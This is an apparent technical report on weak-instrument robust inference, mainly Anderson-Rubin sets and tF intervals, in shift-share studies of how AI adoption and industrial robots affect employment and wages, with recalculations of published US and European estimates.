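Standard errors are the hardest part, because Meng's proof requires independent clusters and AKM0 assumes linear controls. Substituting residuals isn't enough to combine the two methods, because the equivalence between regional and industry-level regressions requires the residuals of the outcome and treatment to have exactly zero correlation with the controls in the sample, which least squares guarantees but machine learning doesn't. A researcher could still put the cross-fitted residuals into the AKM0 formula and check its accuracy by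 simulating random shifts.

The two corrections compound in reducing F. Suppose an AI instrument has an F of 40 with linear controls and state clustering. If flexible controls remove half of its remaining variance and leave the first-stage slope unchanged, F falls to about 20. If accounting for shared industries then doubles the standard error, F falls to 5. The AR set would still be bounded, but only just, and would probably be too wide to be very informative about the size of the effect.

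No published study appears to have done this for AI adoption. Baiardi and colleagues study only migration, and Meng's applications concern schooling, health insurance and bail. A researcher could try it with the commuting-zone data behind the existing AI estimates, but would need the zone-level controls and industry shares as well as the published coefficients. Readers can use published tables to recalculate an AR set for the original linear controls but not for flexible ones, because the tables don't contain the residuals.

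## What robust inference does to estimates of AI adoption's effects

In their study of AI and jobs, Bonfiglioli and colleagues report the first stage, the reduced form and the 2SLS estimate, which together are enough to calculate an AR set. The coefficients below come from their February 2024 manuscript, which has the same main conclusions as the article published in *Economic Policy* in January 2025. Most other studies of AI adoption publish less, but an estimate, its standard error and an F statistic still limit what the AR set can be.

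### A full recalculation for US commuting zones

The outcome is the change in a zone's employment-to-population ratio over 2000–2010 or 2010–2020. AI adoption is the number of AI-related jobs the zone added during the same decade, divided by its total employment in 2000.

| | Region and decade effects only | All controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | 9.695 (1.128) | 9.599 (1.813) |
| Reduced form | −6.507 (1.447) | −15.298 (3.279) |
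| 2SLS estimate | −0.671 (0.157) | −1.594 (0.377) |
| F | 73.8 | 28.0 |
| Recovered covariance | −0.26 | −1.88 |
| Wald interval | −0.98 to −0.36 | −2.33 to −0.86 |
| AR set | −1.01 to −0.38 | −2.57 to −0.94 |

Bonfiglioli and colleagues report the first four rows. The covariances, Wald intervals and AR sets are new calculations from those rows and use the manuscript's state-clustered standard errors.

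For the version with all controls, Angrist and Kolesár's rearranged formula gives the covariance of the reduced-form and first-stage coefficients:

$$\sigma_{\delta\pi} = \frac{1.813^2 \times 1.594^2 - 9.599^2 \times 0.377^2 + 3.279^2}{2 \times (-1.594)} = \frac{8.35 - 13.10 + 10.75}{-3.188} = -1.88$$

Putting this into the quadratic for the AR set gives

$$79.5\,b^2 + 279.2\,b + 192.7 \le 0$$

The AR set is the interval between the two roots, −2.57 and −0.94. It is 10 percent longer than the Wald interval and lies further from zero. The reduced form also gives slightly stronger evidence against a zero effect than the 2SLS estimate does, with a t-statistic of −4.7 compared with −4.2.

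Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that the employment ratio in a zone with average AI adoption would have grown by 0.6 percentage points more without any AI. The AR set gives a range of 0.4 to 1.0 points. If about half of a zone's residents work, the coefficient implies that one extra AI-related job per 100 workers, or half a job per 100 residents, is associated with 1.6 fewer jobs per 100 residents in total. That is about three fewer jobs for each extra AI-related job, with an AR range of roughly two to five. These estimates compare zones, so they do not measure a national loss.

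The same figures imply that the covariance between the sampling errors in $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\delta - \hat\beta\hat\pi$ is −1.88 + 1.594 × 1.813² = 3.35, so $\rho$, which measures the endogeneity, is about 0.51. Local booms would produce this positive sign. Angrist and Kolesár's limit for an accurate 5 percent test at any instrument strength is 0.565, so the ordinary t-test was probably reliable here, though $\rho$ is not far below the limit.

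The choice of controls matters far more than the choice of interval. Adding the full list of controls barely changes the first stage but more than doubles the reduced form, and the two AR sets hardly overlap. Zones with AI-prone industries presumably had other advantages, such as more graduates, that raised employment and hid some of the losses. Since controlling for observed characteristics changes the estimate by a factor of 2.4, unobserved ones could also change it a good deal, in either direction. A confidence set for a single specification does not account for that.

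The AR set may not be robust to errors that are correlated across zones with similar industries. Bonfiglioli and colleagues tried seven other confidence intervals, six with different clustering and one based on the industry-level method of Borusyak and colleagues, and all were very similar to the original. But these are Wald intervals rather than AR sets, and because two computing industries account for much of the variation in the shifts, the industry-level approximation may be less reliable than one would expect with 188 industries. Still, the correct standard errors would have to be about 2.4 times the reported ones for the AR set to include zero. If they were twice as large, F would be 7 and the set would run from −5.4 to −0.3. If flexible controls also removed half of the instrument's remaining variance without changing the first-stage slope, F would fall to 3.5 and the set would be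 unbounded.

Lee's profiled AR test supports a similar calculation for the exclusion restriction. The confidence set includes zero once the researcher allows the instrument a direct effect of 15.298 − 1.96 × 3.279 = 8.9, or 58 percent of the reduced form. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found a threshold close to this, about 60 percent, using a 90 percent interval and a different scaling of the direct effect.

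### Stricter specifications and the missing correlation

Bonfiglioli and colleagues also report seven versions meant to account for other shocks that hit zones at the same time as AI. F is between 11 and 21 in five of them. These tables omit the reduced form's standard error, so the covariance can no longer be recovered.

The version that drops the tenth of zones with the most AI adoption in each decade shows why this matters. The estimate is −2.536 (1.274) and F is 20.6. The reduced-form coefficient must be −2.536 × 4.754 = −12.06, since the first stage is 4.754. Its standard error depends on $r$, the correlation between the sampling errors in the reduced form and the first stage. Writing the covariance as $r\sigma_\delta\sigma_\pi$ in the formula for the 2SLS standard error gives

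$$\sigma_\delta^2 + 5.31\,r\,\sigma_\delta - 29.6 = 0$$

If $r$ is zero, the standard error is 5.44, the t-statistic is −2.2 and the AR set runs from −5.9 to −0.3. If $r$ is −0.32, as in the main specification, the standard error is 6.36, the t-statistic is −1.9 and the AR set runs from −5.4 to 0.1. The AR set excludes zero only if $r$ is above about −0.25, and the table does not contain enough information to determine whether it is.

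Two effects push the correlation $r$ in opposite directions. Booms raise both adoption and employment, which makes $r$ more positive, but if AI destroys jobs, zones that adopt more by chance also lose more jobs, which makes it more negative. In the main specification, the first effect contributes 3.35 to the covariance and the second contributes −5.24, leaving −1.88 after rounding, so $r$ is negative. The balance could easily be different among zones with less adoption.

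The last column of this table gives the value that $r$ would have to fall below for the AR set to include zero.

| Version | Estimate | F | Wald interval | AR set includes zero if r is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups by employment change | −1.131 (0.229) | 47.5 | −1.58 to −0.68 | Never |
| Groups by AI adoption | −2.965 (0.940) | 13.8 | −4.81 to −1.12 | −0.85 |
| Both sets of groups | −2.421 (0.810) | 11.3 | −4.01 to −0.83 | −0.78 |
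| Without top-adopting zones | −2.536 (1.274) | 20.6 | −5.03 to −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Shifts leave out the zone | −2.222 (1.132) | 12.3 | −4.44 to 0.00 | −0.28 |
| Without industries with top shifts | −1.945 (0.656) | 14.1 | −3.23 to −0.66 | −0.80 |
| Control for industry growth | −1.345 (0.320) | 22.9 | −1.97 to −0.72 | Never |

Two of the seven results are therefore in doubt, including the leave-one-out version. The manuscript already marks both as significant only at the 10 percent level. The more cautious tF correction also makes the version with both sets of groups insignificant, because its t-statistic is about −3.0 and the critical value at an F of 11.3 is above 3.0.

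"Never" in the table comes from a simple bound. The reduced-form error is the sum of the error in $\hat\delta - \hat\beta\hat\pi$ and $\hat\beta$ times the error in $\hat\pi$, and the standard error of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard errors. Dividing through by the size of the reduced form gives

$$\frac{1}{|t_\delta|} \le \frac{1}{|t_\beta|} + \frac{1}{\sqrt F}$$

where $t_\delta$ and $t_\beta$ are the t-statistics of the reduced form and the 2SLS estimate. If the right-hand side is below 1/1.96 = 0.51, the AR test must reject a zero effect, whatever $r$ is. This works for any one-instrument study whose estimate and F come from the same sample, controls and clustering.

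By this bound, the result holds in all the checks for underlying trends. Bonfiglioli and colleagues added constants for each state or each zone, separate decade effects for each region or each state, and earlier employment growth. The estimates ranged from −1.2 to −1.5 and F from 19.7 to 48.9. The version with separate decade effects for each state comes closest to failing, with a right-hand side of 1/3.64 + 1/4.44 = 0.50. When they include all their controls for other technologies, capital, value added and offshoring at once, F falls to 13.9 and the estimate is −2.185 (0.660). The AR set then includes zero only if $r$ is below −0.88, which seems unlikely.

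The versions that group zones by AI adoption or drop the top adopters have a more basic problem. Their estimates are larger than the main one only because the first stage falls by about half, from 9.6 to between 4.5 and 4.8. Their reduced forms are smaller in magnitude, between −10.8 and −13.4 compared with −15.3.

Selecting on adoption can create a negative estimate even if AI has no effect. If two zones have equal adoption but different instrument values, the zone with the lower value must have had stronger local reasons to adopt AI, such as a boom that would also have raised its employment. Among zones with similar adoption, a higher instrument value therefore goes with weaker employment growth for reasons unrelated to AI. The AR test can't correct this, because the instrument is no longer independent of local demand within the group. These versions are weak evidence for a larger effect,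 regardless of their intervals.

### Which groups' losses survive

All the results for separate groups of workers use the same first stage, with an F of 28, so the bound guarantees that the AR test rejects zero whenever the 2SLS t-statistic is above 3.11 in absolute value. The losses for men, women, workers aged 25 to 44 and workers without a degree all meet this condition, as do the fall in service-sector employment and the rise in the share of people outside the labour force. The loss in manufacturing employment, −0.725 (0.253), has a t-statistic of −2.9 and falls just short, but the AR test would fail to reject zero only if $r$ were strongly negative.

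The conclusion that AI works through services more than manufacturing is less secure. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues split AI adoption by sector, they estimated an effect of −1.405 (0.422) outside manufacturing and 1.127 (1.878) within it. The Wald interval for manufacturing runs from −2.6 to 4.8, which includes −1.4, and with an F of 12.5 the tF interval is wider. The data show a negative effect of adoption in services, but the manufacturing estimate is too imprecise to show whether the effect there is different.

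Among graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations, the estimate is positive and very precise, at 0.577 (0.042). Much of this gain is probably mechanical, because the 19 AI-related occupations are nearly all STEM occupations, so an extra AI-related job raises both the measure of adoption and the outcome. If half of residents work, one more such job per 100 workers automatically adds about 0.5 jobs per 100 residents, which is most of the estimated gain. Tests of instrument strength would not detect this problem. Because the STEM estimate is positive, the loss among all other workers is about 2.1 jobs per 100 residents, larger than the total loss of 1.6.

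### Estimates with a strong first stage but no reduced form

Huang studies the same 722 zones but measures AI adoption by the share of firms using it rather than by AI-related jobs. Huang finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in this share lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.976 percentage points between 2010 and 2021. The coefficient is −7.511 (3.067), with a first stage of 0.075 (0.010) and an F of 58.2. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.13 percentage points of firms (0.976/7.511), so the coefficient describes very small differences in adoption and shouldn't be scaled up to a whole percentage point.

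Huang has no direct measure of AI use by zone, so the treatment is itself a prediction from 2010 industry shares and national adoption rates. The first-stage F is high because industries tend to stay where they are and the same industries adopt AI in Europe and America. The high F is not evidence that firms in a given zone have taken up AI.

The Wald interval for the coefficient runs from −13.5 to −1.5. The tF critical value for an F of 49, which is slightly too cautious here, widens it to between −14.1 and −0.9, or a loss of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation. The AR set excludes zero unless $r$ is below −0.83. With the correlation of −0.32 from Bonfiglioli and colleagues' main specification, it would run from about −13.7 to −1.3, which is close to the Wald interval, so a weak instrument is not the main problem.

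The year used for the industry shares makes more difference:

| Industry shares | Estimate | F | AR set includes zero if r is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | −7.511 (3.067) | 58.2 | −0.83 |
| 1995 | −5.699 (2.979) | 52.8 | −0.04 |
| Average of 1990 to 1995 | −8.375 (3.129) | 57.3 | Never |
| 1990, without the top 1 percent of zones | −8.968 (4.156) | 41.5 | −0.44 |

With 1995 shares, the ordinary interval includes zero, and the AR set would too if the correlation were mildly negative. Huang prefers 1990 shares because information technology had had less time to change the industry mix by then. That is reasonable, but a result that depends on using shares from 1990 rather than 1995 is fragile.

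The state-clustered standard errors may also be too small. If $r$ lies between −0.32 and zero, the reduced form for the main estimate has a t-statistic of about −2.3 to −2.6. Zero would then enter the AR set if the correct standard errors were only 20 to 30 percent larger than the state-clustered ones, which is plausible with 27 industries. In Ferman's simulation of the robot study, which has 19 industries, state-clustered tests rejected a true null in about 26 percent of samples after the estimated effect was removed. Standard errors about 40 percent too small would produce that rate, although the same check on earlier outcomes showed no problem.

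Huang's May 2025 revision keeps the same employment estimates and adds wages, which fell by 2.34 percent for each standard deviation of AI exposure, though Huang describes the wage estimates as less precise. Huang also uses a model of trade between regions to calculate national effects. If one more firm in a thousand adopts AI, the national employment ratio changes by between −0.20 and 0.15 percentage points, depending on how much AI lowers costs. The model reproduces the local estimates exactly, without allowing for their sampling error, even though the tF interval for the local effect of the same change runs from −1.4 to −0.1 points.

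*From Exposure to Adoption*, the European study of tasks, also has a strong first stage. It compares 344 occupation-country cells and includes only people who use a computer at work. The two outcomes are the share of workers who say technology has removed some of their tasks and the share who say it has created new ones. The tF intervals below use critical values interpolated from Lee and colleagues' table.

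| Version | F | Tasks removed | tF interval | Tasks created | tF interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main instrument | 43.2 | −0.251 (0.134) | −0.55 to 0.05 | 0.100 (0.164) | −0.27 to 0.47 |
| Control for remote work | 18.7 | −0.476 (0.275) | −1.22 to 0.27 | −0.006 (0.283) | −0.77 to 0.76 |
| Shift from a survey of firms | 32.5 | −0.238 (0.129) | −0.54 to 0.07 | 0.070 (0.225) | −0.46 to 0.60 |

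The study concludes that early adoption had no detectable effect on tasks. For new tasks, the effect is indeed not statistically significant, since the reduced-form t-statistic in the main version can't exceed 0.7 whatever the correlation. But the interval is wide. If AI use in a cell rises by 10 percentage points, the change in the share of workers with new tasks could be anywhere from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 4.7 points.

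Workers who use AI are also 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report new tasks, according to a separate regression on individuals. Selection into AI use could explain this gap, yet the instrumental estimate of 0.100 is the same size. The instrument has made the estimate much less precise without moving it, so the data can't distinguish between no effect and an effect as large as the raw gap. (The samples differ a little, because the individual regression isn't limited to computer users.)

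The estimate for removed tasks, −0.251, is closer to significance and has an unexpected sign. It implies that AI use makes people less likely to say that technology has removed tasks. Its reduced-form t-statistic could be from −1.5 to −2.6, and with a correlation of zero the AR set would run from −0.55 to almost zero. An AR test might therefore detect an effect where the ordinary test didn't. Individual AI users are 13 points more likely to report removed tasks. The main interval excludes an effect of that size, which supports the study's explanation that much of the gap is due to selection.

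F falls from 43.2 to 18.7 after controlling for remote work, which suggests that part of the instrument's strength came from broader digitalisation. *From Exposure to Adoption* argues that any remaining influence of digitalisation would push the estimates upwards, so the true effects are probably no larger than those reported. This is plausible, but with remote work controlled for, the interval for new tasks is too wide to rule out much.

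### Many technologies or several effects at once

Prytkova and colleagues compare 320 European regions in 32 countries between 2012 and 2019. They find that one standard deviation more exposure to emerging digital technologies raised the employment-to-population ratio by 0.963 percentage points, or 1.83 percent. The gains were 0.704 points for high-skilled workers and 0.527 points for low-skilled workers, though the low-skilled gain is significant only at the 10 percent level. Middle-skilled employment fell by 0.297 points.

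Prytkova and colleagues use AKM0 inference, so their conclusions about significance don't need the correction that the American studies do, unless a few industries dominate the instrument. The June 2025 version of the paper also estimates the effect of each of the 40 technologies separately, controlling for exposure to the others. In these estimates, machine learning is among the technologies that reduce employment, along with industrial robots and mobile payments. 3D printing, remote monitoring and e-learning are among those that raise it.

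Separating the effects of the technologies requires a much stronger instrument. All 40 exposures use the same regional industry shares, so a region with many software firms will have high exposure to several technologies at once. If the other exposures account for 90 percent of the variation in the machine-learning instrument, a first-stage F of 100 falls to 10, other things equal. A strong first stage for total exposure therefore doesn't show that the machine-learning instrument is strong.

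Hampole and colleagues use university hiring networks as an instrument for AI adoption by firms. They face a related difficulty because they estimate two effects at once. They argue that demand for an occupation falls with its average exposure to AI but rises with how much exposure varies across its tasks, since workers can shift to the tasks that AI does badly. Their estimates support both predictions. The total effect on employment is muted because adopting firms become more productive and hire more people across all occupations.

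An AR test for this design must test both effects together. The researcher picks candidate values $b_1$ for the effect of average exposure and $b_2$ for the effect of its spread, subtracts both contributions from employment growth, and tests whether either instrument predicts the remainder. With two instruments instead of one, the critical value rises from 3.84 to 5.99. The pairs that the test does not reject form a region rather than an interval.

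This region can be very large even if each first stage has a high F. Suppose that both instruments raise the spread of exposure by half a point for every point of average exposure. The data then identify only $b_1 + 0.5\,b_2$. If that sum is −0.1, an average effect of −0.2 with a spread effect of 0.2 fits as well as −0.6 with 1.0. Even a precise estimate of the sum would leave the separate effects unknown. To calculate the region, a reader needs the covariances between all the first-stage and reduced-form coefficients, which a standard table of 2SLS results doesn't contain. A simpler check is to regress employment growth on both instruments and test whether both coefficients are zero, which is the AR test of no effect through either channel.

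### Why the signs differ

Weak instruments don't seem to explain why employment falls in the American studies and rises in the European regions, but the studies do differ in what they measure. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' main Anderson-Rubin confidence set comfortably excludes zero, and Prytkova and colleagues use a method that allows for a weak first stage.

| Study | Period | Technology | Outcome | Comparison |
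| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | 2000–2020 | Growth in AI-related jobs | Employment ratio | US commuting zones |
| Huang | 2010–2021 | Share of firms using AI | Employment ratio | US commuting zones |
| Prytkova and colleagues | 2012–2019 | 40 digital technologies | Employment ratio | European regions |
| *From Exposure to Adoption* | 2024 | Workers' use of generative AI | Tasks removed or created | Occupations across countries |
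| Hampole and colleagues | 2010–2023 | Firms' use of AI | Employment | Occupations and firms |

The definition of the technology probably matters most. Using the same regions, years and outcome, Prytkova and colleagues find a positive effect for digital technologies as a group and a negative one for machine learning. Their positive total is therefore compatible with the American losses. They attribute the difference to complementary technologies, which firms tend to adopt together. If they are right, a study of AI alone leaves out part of what happens when firms digitise. However, a government can't use the combined effect of these technologies to predict what would happen if firms adopted more AI and nothing else.

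The meaning of "AI" also depends on the period studied. Firms used little machine learning in the early 2000s, so the AI-related jobs that Bonfiglioli and colleagues count in that decade were largely ordinary programming and network jobs. Their version with a constant for each zone is more relevant to AI than the main estimate because it relies on the change between the two decades, and it still gives −1.299 (0.438). Both American samples end before ChatGPT's release. The European survey of tasks took place mostly in the first half of 2024, when workers had been using tools like ChatGPT for about eighteen months at most.

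Tasks and employment can also change independently. A claims clerk may hand letter-writing to a chatbot and spend the time on difficult cases, which changes the clerk's tasks but not employment. An employer might instead close half of a department and leave the remaining clerks' work as it was. Surveys of workers would exclude those who lost their jobs. A null result for tasks in 2024 therefore neither confirms nor contradicts job losses in the 2010s.

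The choice of comparison group can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, even when studies all measure employment. Suppose that one firm in a town adopts AI, wins customers and hires 10 people, while its local rival lays off 15. A study of firms would find that the adopter did better than its rival by 25 jobs, although a study of towns would find a loss of 5. Huang cites evidence that American public companies investing in AI had faster growth in sales and employment, which may well be true even if their regions lost jobs. The sign could change again at the national level. In Huang's model, national employment rises if AI lowers costs by 27 percent, even though the most exposed zones do worse than the rest.

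The two American studies both find a loss of about one percentage point per standard deviation of adoption. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because they use the same zones, largely the same census data on employment and overlapping years, and so share many of the same unobserved shocks. They also differ on who lost work. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that workers aged 25 to 44 account for 88 percent of the loss, with no clear effect on those over 45, while Huang finds the losses among people aged 16 to 25 and those over 46. If both instruments had isolated the same effect of AI, the losses should have fallen on roughly the same people.

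## Industrial robots and earlier automation

Researchers have used the shift-share method to study industrial robots for longer than any other form of automation. The International Federation of Robotics surveys robot suppliers every year and has counts by country and industry going back to 1993. Researchers can therefore build their shifts from counts of installed robots, whereas most AI studies have to start from an exposure score.

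### The American robot instrument

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the economy into 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. Each industry's shift is its average "adjusted penetration" of robots in five European countries between 1993 and 2007:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_j \left(\frac{M_{jk}^{2007} - M_{jk}^{1993}}{L_{jk}} - G_{jk}\,\frac{M_{jk}^{1993}}{L_{jk}}\right)$$

$M_{jk}$ is the number of robots in industry $k$ of country $j$, $L_{jk}$ is the number of workers in 1990 and $G_{jk}$ is the growth of output. The last term subtracts the robots an industry would have bought just to expand with its old methods. If an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers, ends with 25 and its output grows by 20 percent, its shift is 15 − 2 = 13.

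The five countries are Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their robot purchases should reflect what the technology could do rather than American conditions. The instrument weights these shifts by each commuting zone's industry shares in 1970. The variable it predicts weights American robot growth by industry shares in 1990.

Nobody has data on robots by commuting zone, so this first stage links one prediction to another, as in Huang's study of AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo have some indirect evidence of local adoption, because companies that install and program robots are more common in the zones with high values of the instrument.

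### Recalculating the American estimates

The effects below are for one more robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. Effects on the employment-to-population ratio are in percentage points, and effects on hourly wages are in percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo report the first four rows. The other rows are new calculations from those figures, using state-clustered standard errors.

| | Employment ratio | Hourly wages |
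| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| F | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| Reduced form | −0.448 (0.059) | −0.884 (0.132) |
| 2SLS estimate | −0.388 (0.091) | −0.768 (0.148) |
| Recovered covariance | 0.0020 | −0.0073 |
| Wald interval | −0.57 to −0.21 | −1.06 to −0.48 |
| AR set | −0.64 to −0.25 | −1.16 to −0.53 |

Both AR sets are about 10 percent longer than the Wald intervals and lie further from zero. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's conversion, the employment estimate means that each robot costs about six jobs in its own zone relative to others. The AR set gives a range of roughly four to eleven. (The national figure of 3.3 jobs is lower because their model lets other zones gain from cheaper goods.)

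From the same numbers, the endogeneity $\rho$ is about 0.83 for employment and 0.67 for wages. The employment figure is above Angrist and Kolesár's limit of 0.76, so a weak instrument would have made the ordinary interval unreliable, but with an F of 34 the interval is usable. One would expect a high positive $\rho$ if expanding industries bought more robots. The high $\rho$ also explains why the t-statistic is −7.6 in the reduced form but only −4.3 for the 2SLS estimate.

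The period matters more than the type of interval:

| Period | F (employment) | Employment ratio | Hourly wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2007 | 33.6 | −0.388 (0.091) | −0.768 (0.148) |
| 1990–2014 | 73.3 | −0.250 (0.080) | −1.128 (0.170) |
| 2000–2007 | 124.3 | −0.585 (0.067) | −1.191 (0.176) |
| 2000–2014 | 299.0 | −0.339 (0.067) | −1.601 (0.191) |

The AR test rejects a zero effect in every row, whatever the missing covariances are, but the employment estimates differ by a factor of more than two. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept falling after 2007 and that this may have reversed some of the job losses. F is lowest for 1990–2007 probably because American robot counts by industry begin only in 2004. For that period, Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled growth from 2004 to 2007 up to 14 years.

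Their check for earlier trends is fairly reassuring. Regressing the change in the employment ratio from 1970 to 1990 on later robot exposure gives 0.006 (0.070), in the same 14-year units. An existing trend at the bottom of the confidence interval would account for about 30 percent of the reduced form. They also used lasso to select from a large set of covariates, and the estimates changed little. The control for light manufacturing does matter, because textiles and paper were shrinking for other reasons and bought few robots. Without it, the employment estimates are about 30 percent smaller.

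### Car making and the 19 industries

Car makers own 38 percent of industrial robots. The share of workers in car making explains 67 percent of the variation in robot exposure across zones. The industry's Rotemberg weight, its share in the combined estimate, is between 50 and 90 percent depending on the specification. The robot instrument therefore largely compares car towns with other towns, so anything else that happened to American car towns after 1990 could affect the result.

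Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by splitting exposure into a car component and a component for the other 18 industries, and entering both in the reduced form. With all controls, the employment coefficient is −0.459 (0.065) for cars and −0.370 (0.117) for the other industries. Dropping the ten most exposed zones, most of which are in Michigan, gives a combined coefficient of −0.572 (0.138). Car making therefore isn't the only source of the employment result. The evidence outside car making is weaker for wages, with a coefficient of −0.715 (0.331) over the whole period and a statistically insignificant −1.144 (0.741) when they compare the 1990s with the 2000s.

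They also recalculated the standard errors with the method of Borusyak and colleagues, which allows for shared industry shocks, and found no systematic difference. This is weaker support than it sounds, because shock-robust tests did badly in Ferman's simulations of this design. State-clustered tests did little better, with as many false positives as one would expect if the correct standard errors were 1.7 times the reported ones.

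Scaling all the standard errors up by 1.7 lowers F to about 11 and widens the AR set for employment to between −1.06 and −0.17. The set still excludes zero, and would include it only if the original standard errors were 3.9 times too small. The same scaling would reduce the t-statistic for the 18 other industries from −3.2 to −1.8. So the negative sign of the overall employment effect doesn't depend on the method of inference, but the claim that it holds outside car making might. The correction for the 18 industries is only a rough guide, because their shifts are less concentrated than those of the full set of industries.

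### Replaceable hours, a forerunner of AI exposure

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and did not significantly reduce total employment, though the low-skilled share of employment fell. In an earlier summary of the work, they also reported that robots raised wages.

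Their main instrument is an occupation score averaged within each industry, the same construction that AI researchers now use. They took the list of jobs that robots do, such as welding, painting and assembly, and marked an American occupation as replaceable if its 1980 census title matched at least one of them. An industry's score is the share of its 1980 hours worked by people in replaceable occupations. If welders work 30 percent of an industry's hours and painters 10 percent, and nobody else is replaceable, the industry scores 0.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the index closely tracks the robots that European industries later installed, a check that most AI indices have not yet had.

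The instrument assigns every country the same American industry scores, so it takes only 14 values, one for each industry, even though the baseline regressions have 224 observations. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz (2015) plots the whole first stage as 14 points. Researchers also can't control for fixed differences between industries, because those controls would absorb the instrument entirely.

### What drives the industry results

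Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work*, re-analysed the data and found that the results depend heavily on which industries are in the sample. Nine manufacturing industries and mining added an average of 1.8 robots per million hours worked, compared with 0.03 in agriculture, construction, utilities, and education and research. Graetz and Michaels measured adoption by an industry's percentile rank, which gives the tiny differences within the second group far more weight than the number of robots added per million hours would.

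The table compares estimates for all 14 industries with estimates for the ten that use robots. All the estimates control for trade and workers' age, and the wage estimates also control for the change in the share of women. Each coefficient is the effect, in log points, of moving from the bottom of the adoption ranking to the top. The estimates and F statistics come from Bekhtiar and colleagues, but the tF intervals were calculated for this report, with critical values interpolated from the table of Lee, McCrary and colleagues. The report uses tF intervals because the published tables don't contain enough information to recover AR sets.

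| Outcome | All 14: F | Estimate | tF interval | Ten robot users: F | Estimate | tF interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity | 33.7 | 1.207 (0.312) | 0.47 to 1.94 | 21.6 | 0.614 (0.294) | −0.15 to 1.37 |
| Hours worked | 33.7 | −0.682 (0.317) | −1.43 to 0.06 | 21.6 | 0.617 (0.356) | −0.30 to 1.54 |
| Wages | 30.4 | 0.049 (0.037) | −0.04 to 0.14 | 25.6 | −0.054 (0.011) | −0.08 to −0.03 |

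Dropping the four industries without robots halves the estimated productivity gain and reverses the signs of the estimated effects on hours and wages. With roughly the original controls, the full-sample wage effect was 0.084, and its tF interval of 0.03 to 0.14 excludes zero. Bekhtiar and colleagues attribute the full-sample loss of hours to the difference between manufacturing and mining, where hours fell by about 16 percent, and other industries, where they rose by about 2 percent. Any variable that is higher in manufacturing and mining will therefore appear to reduce hours. Their positive hours estimate among robot-using industries largely reflects growing output, because it shrinks to 0.055 when they control for value added and prices.

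The fall in hours across all industries and the productivity gain among robot users are significant under the ordinary test but not after the tF correction. The changes of sign come from what the instrument compares, and no method of inference could have revealed them, because F was above 20 in both samples.

The negative wage effect remains after the correction, but its standard error of 0.011 is hard to trust. The instrument takes ten values in that sample, and Ferman's simulations showed that clustered tests reject too often with so few groups. The estimates could also be biased if Bekhtiar and colleagues chose their sample based on robot adoption. They selected it by sector rather than by robot counts, which limits the problem, and leaving out mining doesn't change their conclusions.

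Graetz and Michaels used a second instrument for robot adoption, the extent to which an industry's tasks require reaching and handling. It predicts more robots across all 14 industries, with a first-stage F between 19 and 27, but fewer robots within manufacturing. In one manufacturing specification F is 10.6, so a researcher who checked only the usual threshold of 10 would have accepted the instrument and found that robots lower productivity. Checking the sign of the first stage would have caught the mistake. Adding mining to the manufacturing sample reduces F to between 0.5 and 1.0, and because this is below 3.84, the 95 percent Anderson-Rubin confidence set must be unbounded.

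AI exposure scores carry the same risk. They separate office industries from the rest much as replaceable hours separate factories from schools, so the first stage is worth re-estimating among office industries alone.

### Germany and France

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, so many that Acemoglu and Restrepo left it out of their instrument as a poor guide to American adoption. Yet Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no net loss of employment there because, as Bekhtiar and colleagues recount, new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Average wages fell in the more exposed regions, but workers who stayed at the same firm gained, while those who had to move typically lost.

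Manufacturing jobs fell in both the United States and Germany, so the disagreement is about services. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate losses in construction, retail and personal services, which they attribute to laid-off workers spending less. For Germany, inference matters mainly for judging how precise the estimate is. An Anderson-Rubin confidence set for total employment would show whether the German data rule out a loss of 0.25 points, the smallest in the American range, or are too noisy to detect one.

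French firms illustrate why such studies need an instrument. In data for 1994–2013, Bonfiglioli, Crinò, Fadinger and Gancia (2023) find that firms that import robots also tend to add workers, because strong demand leads them to do both. But exposure to automation that comes from outside the firm reduces employment, so the raw correlation and the causal estimate have opposite signs.

### Two centuries of patents

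Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, extend the method to American occupations from 1850 onwards. No database describes what workers did in 1850, so they had a language model with web search write a task list for every census occupation in every decade. They compared the text of these tasks with patent summaries. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the two are more similar than 95 percent of pairs, and its exposure is the share of the period's patents that pass this test.

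Inventors may aim at occupations where labour is scarce, so Liu and colleagues instrument for exposure:

$$Z_j = \sum_c a_{jc}\,\frac{\hat N_c}{P}$$

The share $a_{jc}$ is the fraction of patents in technology class $c$ that resembled task $j$ in the previous decade. The shift $\hat N_c / P$ is the predicted number of new patents in that class, $\hat N_c$, divided by the total number of new patents, $P$. The prediction uses breakthroughs in other classes 5 to 20 years earlier. For example, advances in information storage predict more computing patents later, and this higher prediction raises the instrument for clerical tasks that resemble computing patents.

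Like Hampole and colleagues, they estimate separate effects for the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and for the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks. Each estimate is the change in employment, in log points times 100, for a one-standard-deviation increase in one of these measures.

| | Ten years: OLS | Ten years: IV | Twenty years: OLS | Twenty years: IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
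| Average exposure | −11.6 (2.26) | −11.4 (2.42) | −21.9 (3.56) | −21.6 (3.78) |
| Concentration | 7.16 (2.38) | 6.31 (2.62) | 12.8 (3.82) | 10.3 (4.19) |

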